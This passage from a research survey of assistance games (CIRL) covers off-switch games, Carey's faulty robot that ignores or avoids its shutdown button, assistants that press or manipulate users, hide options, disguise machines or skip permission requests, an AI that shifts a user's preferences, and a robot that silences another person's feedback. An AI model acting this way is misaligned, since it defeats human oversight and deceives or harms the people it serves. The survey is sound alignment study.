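- A robot that uses the value of θ under which her orders are most likely, and ignores its prior beliefs, is more obedient to her first order than any other robot of this kind. Its behaviour also doesn't change if it misjudges how rational she is, whereas the theoretically best robot's does.
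- Because such a robot should nearly always follow the first order, a refusal to do so is a sign that its model lacks a feature. It can then fall back on obedience.

A second reply is that a robot can still have reason to defer after it learns θ. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that a robot might know exactly what the human wants but lack some fact about the world, and so choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. But differences in knowledge can also give a robot reason not to defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, even AI agents that assist perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown.

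Neither reply solves the problem of a robot whose set of possible goals leaves out the right one. The article on updated deference treats this problem as open and suggests that the AI would need some way to believe that its reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after it accounts for that possibility.

### A wrong belief about pressed answers

The argument against manipulation has a similar weakness, because it relies on the robot knowing how its interference affects what people tell it. In the choice between products A and B, asking plainly has an expected value of 0.72, while pressing the human has an expected value of 0.5 because she always says A under pressure. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that answers given under pressure are always accurate. It then expects pressing to yield 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so it presses her. She says A, the robot makes A, and the true expected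 value is 0.5.

This robot has the objective that CIRL prescribes, and it manipulates her because it thinks this will help it serve her. If it thinks the answers she gives under pressure are equally reliable for both products, it will press her whenever it believes they are accurate more than 90 per cent of the time.

Experience might not correct the mistake. A robot that presses many customers would expect about half of them to say B, so ten answers of A in a row would give it reason to suspect an error. But it might instead conclude that almost everyone wants A, which explains the answers just as well.

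### Carey's shutdown games

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a mistake in the robot's reward function can affect shutdown. In his games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot does not consider that such an error is possible.

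A robot with the correct formula learns θ from the human's orders and follows them. A robot with the error calculates that the risky route is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it never takes the safe one, even when ordered to. In 5 per cent of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even with perfect orders, the average result in the first game is about −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and several ways to make the robot respect it.

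| Game | What the faulty robot does when told to shut down | Can the human get a positive average result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No, it is negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | No, it is negative |
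| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct robot | No, it is 0 |
| As above, but the reward only makes up for what it loses by shutting down, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| The same compensation, but avoiding the button brings a small benefit | Avoids the button | No, it is negative |

The human gets 0.9 on average if she always orders the safe route first and then orders a shutdown if the robot doesn't take it, because the correct robot earns 1 and the faulty one earns 0. In the last two games, the outcome depends on a trivial cost or benefit that could easily go either way. For example, the robot might find a use for the materials in the button.

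The theorems about deference do not apply to the faulty robot because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, given the evidence. In this example, allowing for a sign error would solve the problem. If the robot gave the correct formula a 10 per cent chance, an order to take the safe route would convince it that its own formula was probably wrong, because almost nobody would give that order if its formula were right.

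Carey answers that the same problem can come from a wrong prior, a wrong discount rate or a wrong way of classifying actions, and that designers can't list every possible mistake. He gives a counterexample to a test proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys the human for a trial period and becomes autonomous only if it can predict her orders. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot will predict her orders perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action forever.

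Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism that relies on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module that can override the robot's actions and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but he does not do so in his paper.

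### One prior for two operators

*Human Control* distinguishes two properties people might want in a robot they can switch off. A shutdown-aligned robot shuts down whenever it should, even if it works this out for itself. A shutdown-instructable robot obeys the command to shut down, makes sure the human is in a position to give the command when needed, and does not make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do harm.

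The difference matters when the robot manipulates people. A chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. It would be shutdown aligned, since it would stop exactly when it should. But if she simply wants the chatbot to obey her, this policy would leave her worse off than switching the chatbot off.

According to *Human Control*, a CIRL robot is shutdown aligned if it has learned the human's values, can control whether it shuts down, knows everything she observed apart from those values, and can rely on her never to request an unnecessary shutdown. The robot can do badly if it is wrong about how she reacts to manipulation. In the paper's example, manipulation shifts the human's report of her preferred option (0, 1 or 2) up by one. The example also includes a second operator, whose report it shifts down. (The paper's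 text describes the second operator as always truthful, but the policy it gives as best for her makes sense only if manipulation shifts her reports down.)

| Policy | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulate her and decode the report correctly | More than 2/3 |
| Do not manipulate her, and do what she says | 2/3 with either operator |
| Shut down | 0 |
| Manipulate her and decode the report for the wrong operator | −2/3 |

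A robot that expects one operator but works with the other corrects for the wrong shift, so it picks the wrong option every time. *Human Control* concludes that no single CIRL policy of this kind does well with both operators, while a robot that leaves the operator alone and obeys her does well with either.

The failure depends on how confident the robot is in one model of the human. If it thought the two operators equally likely, it would gain from manipulation only if correct decoding were worth more than 2. A robot that accounted for its uncertainty about people would therefore often have a reason not to manipulate them, but the CIRL definition doesn't ensure that a robot will account for it.

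### Why the robot cannot simply learn the human model

Engineers usually correct a wrong model by collecting more data. To learn how the human's behaviour depends on θ, however, the robot would need examples of her behaviour paired with the value of θ, and it never observes θ. It has to infer both what she wants and how she makes mistakes from the same behaviour.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the human wants A or B. It also thinks it equally likely that people under pressure answer accurately or always say A. When she says A under pressure, the robot can rule out only the possibility that she wants B and answers accurately, so its belief that she wants A rises to two-thirds. Pressing her again won't change this belief, because she would say A every time under all the remaining possibilities.

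A plain question would help only because the robot already assumes that plain answers are right 90 per cent of the time. Nobody could have measured that figure without some other way of knowing what people wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy perfectly still has to divide it into p and R, and for every reward function, there is some planner that produces her policy. Three of the possible explanations are:

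- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
- She is perfectly irrational. Her reward function is the negative of the previous one, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.

Watching her in more situations does not help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. If the observer cannot choose between the explanations, then whatever it does for her, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible under any reward function.

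Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A programmer can build each of the three explanations above from her policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. An accurate account of her wishes and biases is longer. For any such account, there is another of similar length that reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that she has the opposite wishes and acts against them.

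This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. The conclusion also has limits, since people do infer what others want and often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about one another that observation alone can't provide. They call these normative assumptions and think designers will have to build some of them into the robot. With CIRL, designers still have to put such assumptions into the human model.

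Their framework also offers a way to describe manipulation. An agent may be manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her actions serve her own reward function very badly. This definition fits the robot that presses its customer, but applying it requires knowing what she wants.

### Feedback based on mistaken beliefs

The ε in the off-switch example stands for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many decisions. A person with a false belief about how the world works makes the same mistake every time. If she avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, a robot that assumes she knows it is safe may infer that she likes long routes.

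Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested in 2026 whether such beliefs affect the feedback people give. Their 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some saw a map covered in grass, and others saw a map covered in ice. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of each group that the ground was safe and stable, and the other half that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants could not find out whether their beliefs were right.

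Participants first rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback in three ways: by choosing between two routes, by dragging points to correct a route, and by placing obstacles that stopped the elf's plan and forced a new one. Placing obstacles is a variant of the off switch. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best ones for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

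| Effect of the "safe" instruction on feedback, in standard deviations | Grass | Ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the participant's belief about slipping | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| By other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The total effect was about one standard deviation on each map, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. Asking people to correct or stop a robot rather than compare its plans would therefore probably not remove the problem.

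Random assignment shows that the instructions changed the feedback. It is less clear how much of the change came from beliefs, because the researchers did not assign beliefs directly, and some participants may have done what they thought the instructions called for. Almost all participants came from one university, and the two descriptions of the ground were more extreme than most real misunderstandings. The researchers also did not train a robot on the feedback, so they did not measure how far a learned reward function would be from what the participants wanted.

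Shaheen and colleagues point out that in an interactive setting such as CIRL, people could correct their beliefs by watching the robot. But a cautious person might stop the robot every time it approached the shortcut, and then neither would learn that the shortcut was safe.

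## Reasons to influence the human that remain in a cooperative game

A CIRL game assumes that both players see the whole state of the world, that θ never changes, and that there is only one human. If any of these assumptions fails, a robot can have reason to influence the human even though it shares her objective and models her correctly.

### When the robot sees what the human does not

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops the first assumption. In its version of the game, each player gets only partial information about the state, and the robot's actions can affect what the human observes. An action interferes with her observations if the robot could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that gave her a more informative observation.

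A robot that shares the human's objective often has good reason to be open with her. Lang and colleagues found that training on ratings can favour an agent that hides errors. In a similar example by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns the log on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns the log on. More generally, an assistant never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it observes nothing beyond what she does.

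This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks her computer which versions of CUDA are available. Four are, but only one works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove entries from the list before she sees it. With the full list, she has a one-in-four chance of picking the right version. If the assistant removes the other three, she is certain to pick it. Removing entries is interference, but every optimal pair of policies requires it.

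This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, by which a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. If the human knows only that some entries are missing, the short list is less informative than the full one. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can also learn from the short list which versions do. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere.

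How much an assistant should hide depends on what it knows. In their simulation, the human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees only the first quality, while the assistant may know the second and can hide products from her. If she always picks the product that looks best among those shown, the average values of her picks are as follows.

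| Products hidden | Assistant knows nothing about the second quality | Assistant knows it for all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The well-informed assistant should hide the two or three products with the lowest second quality. Hiding more would waste too much of what the human knows. If the human chose at random, the assistant should hide four, making the choice for her and raising the average from 1.00 to 1.33.

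The assistant would not need to hide anything if it could send her unlimited messages that took no time or effort. But real messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

### Interfering to learn or to simplify

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, two machines in a computing cluster are free, and both have only ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by Intel and the other by AMD. The human slightly prefers one make, and getting it is worth 1 to her now. She also has a strong preference between CPU machines and machines with graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant knows neither preference. It will later choose between a CPU and a GPU machine for her, and the right choice will be worth 10.

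If the assistant shows her the machines as they are, she picks her favourite make. The assistant doesn't learn which type she prefers and has to guess, so the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it disguises one machine as a GPU machine, she picks by type. She then gets her favourite make only half the time, but the assistant learns which type she prefers, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

The human could make the trick unnecessary by choosing the first machine to signal "GPU" and the second to signal "CPU", but nobody would do that without a prior agreement. The incentive also disappears if both can communicate freely. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, because the human has the information it lacks. The assistant could ask her about a single decision, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

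Human error can provide another reason. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. She makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, following the formula Fisac and colleagues use, with β = 1.

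| What she reads | Apparent difference in value | Chance of a mistake | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full manual | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary is better because she chooses more carefully when she never learns that the choice might hardly matter. The full manual is better for a human who chooses almost at random, because large differences guide her best.

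### Bypassing the off switch of a rational human

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot loses nothing by waiting for a rational human because she knows what its action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each player only part of the relevant information. A human wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant has a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

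| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant can run the code at once, ask for permission, or drop the plan, which is worth 0. If it always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Across both versions, always asking is worth 1 on average.

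The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, the highest possible. To achieve it, the assistant has to run legacy code even on version 2.0, which she would refuse if she knew both facts. Her answers and the assistant's best policy would be the same if she didn't consider what a request means.

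If the assistant could tell the human everything it observes, it could always wait for her decision. But narrowing the information gap without closing it can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average value is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best plan raises the average to 4/3, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her a few more messages can also lead it to ask less.

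Since the payoffs are shared, the human gains on average when the assistant bypasses her. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* points out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. Suppose she minds when the assistant runs code without permission. If this makes her worse off by more than 1 each time, the assistant should drop legacy code and ask only about modern code, for an average payoff of 1.25. An assistant whose objective leaves out this harm will keep bypassing her.

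### Help or manipulation?

A shop assistant who brings out only the shoes in your size is interfering with your observations in the sense of Emmons and colleagues, and few people would object. The shortened list of CUDA versions is similar if the user knows how the assistant shortens it. If she instead thinks the list is complete, she still picks the right version, but she falsely believes that the others are unavailable and may repeat this to a colleague whose computer needs one of them. The model leaves out such consequences.

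The disguised machine is harder to defend. The assistant shows her an option that doesn't exist to see how she reacts, and this works only because she believes the option is real. This exploits her reasoning, so it is manipulation as defined earlier, even though she gains 4.5 on average. The summary of the manual seems harmless as long as she can also open the manual.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Hardly any user of a commercial chatbot knows its policy. They suggest designing systems that reveal when they interfere and let users override the interference, which would be useful for chatbots that search the web and return only a summary. This would make the interference less covert, but the assistant would still have a reason to interfere.

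### Preferences that the robot can change

The second premise of the argument against manipulation was that the robot can't change θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence of values before the game begins, so the assistant still can't influence θ.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) removes this protection. In its dynamic reward MDP, the probability of the next state and the next θ depends on the current state, the current θ and the AI's action. Here θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge what happens, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and these functions may assign different rewards to the same event. If no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous",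 and someone has to decide which θ to judge policies by.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates a day of this material at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates a day of it at +100. If the AI leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Suppose Bob rates a day without the material at 0 whether or not he is a believer, and the AI plans for five days. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, listed here with the value each gives to showing Bob the material every day.

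| Whose judgement counts | Value of five days of conspiracy theories | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Makes him a believer |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | Makes him a believer even if there is only one day |
| Bob's at the start | −500 | If he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Bob's as he would have become without the AI | −500 | Gives up on helping him develop any further |
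| Bob's on each day, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Not allowed | Can rule out nearly everything, including teaching |
| Bob's on the present day only | −100 on the first day, so the AI never starts | Ignores later harm |
| One θ that the designers consider correct | −500 or 500 | The designers have to choose it |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Not allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |

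A CIRL robot that treats θ as fixed at its starting value follows the third rule. It has no direct incentive to make Bob easier to please, but it may hold him to wishes he would have outgrown. The rule can even lead the robot to change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his starting wishes urges him to become a poet and remain one, even though he then rates every period of his life at −10.

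A shorter planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. When Bob's judgement on each day counts, the AI gains from influencing him only if it plans for at least three days, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But a longer horizon helps with clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, because only an AI with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

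The last rule in the table is the researchers' own proposal. Among the policies it allows, the AI must also choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. The rule permits influence that all the versions welcome. But Bob's present self objects to even one day of conspiracy theories, so the AI can only leave him alone.

### Which self should have authority?

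The mathematics does not justify siding with the present Bob against the believer, though most people probably would. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the story were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a child hated the first day but loved every day after it, many parents would want the AI to go ahead.

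There are reasons to let a person's present, earlier or later self judge. The present self is the one living through the moment. An earlier self may have made a commitment for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant can respect either her commitment or her freedom to change her mind. A later self may know more, but it may also be the product of the influence in question.

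The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences substantially change what people value. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant mostly has no access to such experiences and may prevent them if it ties people to their present values. In the paper's population model, stronger ties to past preferences lowered people's welfare, although an assistant that updated quickly could offset part of the loss. The paper also mentions Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves.

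This view avoids giving any one self complete authority, but someone still has to set the weights. If the believer's judgement has more than half the weight, showing Bob the material is the better option. If each self is weighted by the share of the five days for which it exists, the AI can increase the believer's weight by creating him on the first day.

Another approach is to ask how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that come from forming a considered view, from illegitimate ones that an AI might ignore. This fits the common intuition about Bob, but it requires a test of legitimacy, and devising one is close to the problem of defining manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, relative to a baseline that depends on the setting, such as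 the shift a human tutor would have caused. This could protect Bob from a sudden conversion, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones of the same size.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single objective is right for all cases, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question. Their point about everyday help is fair, but a friend does not usually optimise a stated objective over millions of conversations.

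### One robot for several people

When a robot serves several people, it needs a way to combine their wishes, and each person may gain by misleading it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people first show their preferences by working for themselves, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs.

For example, suppose Ann and Luis share an office-supply robot. The robot knows that there are three types of people, who get the following value from a day's output:

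| | Only paperclips | Only staples | A mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate (Ann) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Staple enthusiast (Luis) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Paperclip enthusiast | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If both work honestly, Ann makes a mixture and Luis makes staples. The robot identifies their types and makes staples, because each day of that work gives Ann 2 and Luis 10, the highest total. But if Ann makes only paperclips, the robot mistakes her for an enthusiast. It then makes a mixture, because it calculates that a mixture is worth 12 to the two of them, while paperclips or staples alone are worth 10. Ann now gets 5 a day from the robot's work instead of 2, but Luis gets 6 instead of 10, so the true total falls from 12 to 11.

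By misleading the robot, Ann loses 1 unit of value on each day she works and gains 3 on each day the robot works. She therefore benefits unless she works at least three times as many days as the robot. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, that people's own work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through it.

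They present this as a way around Gibbard's theorem, which implies that any collective decision rule that doesn't involve chance and chooses among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives someone a reason to act strategically. Demonstrations that take work can still make honesty worthwhile. But this solution is least suited to very capable robots, because people want such robots so that they can do less of the work themselves.

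### Several people with a robot each

Each person might instead have their own robot. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two such pairs, which make two types of vaccine. Each robot learns from both humans' feedback. One robot can poison the other pair's human so that he gives no feedback, and it may benefit because this changes what the other robot learns.

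Suppose, for illustration, that Ann's robot is 60 per cent sure which type she wants, and each robot makes one batch. A batch of the right type is worth 1 to her, whichever robot makes it. Luis's robot makes what he asks for if he speaks and copies Ann's robot if he is silent.

| How sure Ann's robot is | Luis is silent | Luis speaks, and his wishes are unrelated to Ann's | Luis speaks, and he agrees with Ann 80% of the time |
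| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

When their wishes are unrelated, Ann's robot does better by silencing Luis. It shares her objective completely and harms someone else to achieve it. (If Ann minded the poisoning, her robot would have to count that against it, but nothing in the game guarantees that she would mind enough.)

Ward proposes that designers give robots a "shared value prior", the assumption that people want similar things. What Luis says is then evidence about what Ann wants, so when her robot is 60 per cent sure of this, it would rather listen to him than manipulate him. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, objects that this is a temporary solution at best. Once the robot has learned what it can about Ann, it has less to learn from Luis and can return to manipulating him, which in the example happens when it is more than 80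 per cent sure. Ward accepts the objection and adds that the prior may be false, or may lead the robot to interrogate Luis.

If another agent can make Luis do anything, and what it makes him do doesn't depend on what he wants, Luis's own robot can learn nothing about his preferences from his behaviour. Ward notes that the possibility of manipulation can have a similar effect, because an observer who can't tell whether someone is manipulating Luis doesn't know how to interpret what he does.

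## Building systems that play assistance games

The arguments for CIRL apply to a robot that plays the game optimally, and optimal play is hard to compute. The robot's best action depends on its belief about θ, so it has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Its later beliefs depend on what the human does, so it has to predict her actions in order to plan, but a human who is teaching the robot chooses those actions with its plan in mind.

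The reduction to a POMDP gets around this, but the number of rules that its imaginary coordinator has to consider for the human grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this growth by changing the Bellman update, the formula that computes the value of acting now from the values of later steps. Planning algorithms often work backwards from the last step, so when they reach an earlier step they have already computed how the robot will respond to each action the human might take. The modified update uses these responses to compute the human's best action for each θ and ignores every other rule.

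They timed both versions on a kitchen game with two ingredients, in which each player prepares one portion or waits.

| Possible recipes | Rules for the human at each step | Standard update | Modified update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

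The modified update also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the robot knows how her choices depend on the value of each action. In a larger kitchen game, a simulated human who taught the robot got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even when she sometimes chose badly. A simulated human who acted as if she were alone got it about 70 per cent of the time if she was otherwise rational, and about 40 per cent if she also sometimes chose badly. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that people do teach the robot.

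### AssistanceZero

Most assistance games that researchers had solved by then had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The goal, θ, is a blueprint of the house that only the human can see. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

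They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a program that played the human, but this barely worked. An action that is right with probability p earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so placing a block raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Untrained assistants are usually wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing.

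To give PPO a clearer signal, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks itself. The shared reward doesn't create this incentive, because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

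Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know the blueprint or what the human will do next, so the AssistanceZero network learns to predict both. The search then repeats these steps many times:

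1. It picks an action for the assistant, guided by the network's suggestions and the results of earlier searches.
2. It draws an action for the human from the network's prediction of her behaviour.
3. It works out the new state of the grid and estimates the reward by averaging over the network's prediction of the blueprint.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not examined before, where the network estimates the value of the rest of the game.

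The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprints and the human's actual moves.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
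| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well without search, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during the game.

### Simulated and real builders

These results depend on the program that plays the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such programs. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible, much like the rational human in CIRL, and predicted real people poorly. They finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Others imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people. They predicted individual actions well, but their small errors added up, and after 20 minutes they had finished 58 to 71 per cent of a house, compared with 95 per cent for people. The researchers chose a combination called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but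 stays close to what the imitator would do. It finished 91 per cent in 20 minutes. Assistants trained with the two efficient builders performed worst across the range of simulated humans, which is a reason not to train assistants to assume that people are perfectly rational.

The main comparison was with an assistant that first learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert human helper, which is similar to how chatbots are usually trained before RLHF. With the piKL human, the imitating assistant built about 3 per cent of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent.

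Sixteen people then built the same house with each kind of help, in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating assistant 1.7 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the rest.

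Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an RLHF assistant in Minecraft. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single actions, since more than half are just movements. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a more helpful builder than imitation does, but it does not test whether the same is true for RLHF.

### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

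AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. In July 2026 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved such guarantees for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees her current θ and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their measure, assistance regret, compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies:

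regret = α × (best pair's total) − (players' total),

where α is the fraction of the best total that the players aim for. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero. Over many rounds, the players therefore earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned.

To see where this number comes from, suppose the human has k actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant needs one response for each signal, and each response satisfies some of her possible preferences. The players want k responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. A simple method picks responses one at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most preferences not yet satisfied. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total, so k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap. This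 bound is 25 per cent for two signals, 35 per cent for ten, and close to 1/e, or 37 per cent, for many.

This is the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a fraction better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a better guarantee would solve the same problem, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The limit applies to the worst case, and many games are easier.

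Learning can also be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which policy to use through actions, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it.

The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular algorithm too, which real users would not do. It also requires that her preferences not depend on what happens in the game. If an opponent could choose them in response to play, then with three possible preferences and two signals, the players could lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best pair, however many rounds they played. Finally, the assistant sees the reward after every round. The robot in the 2016 game never sees it, and real assistants would need a source for it.

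### Correction in one action

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the low shape.

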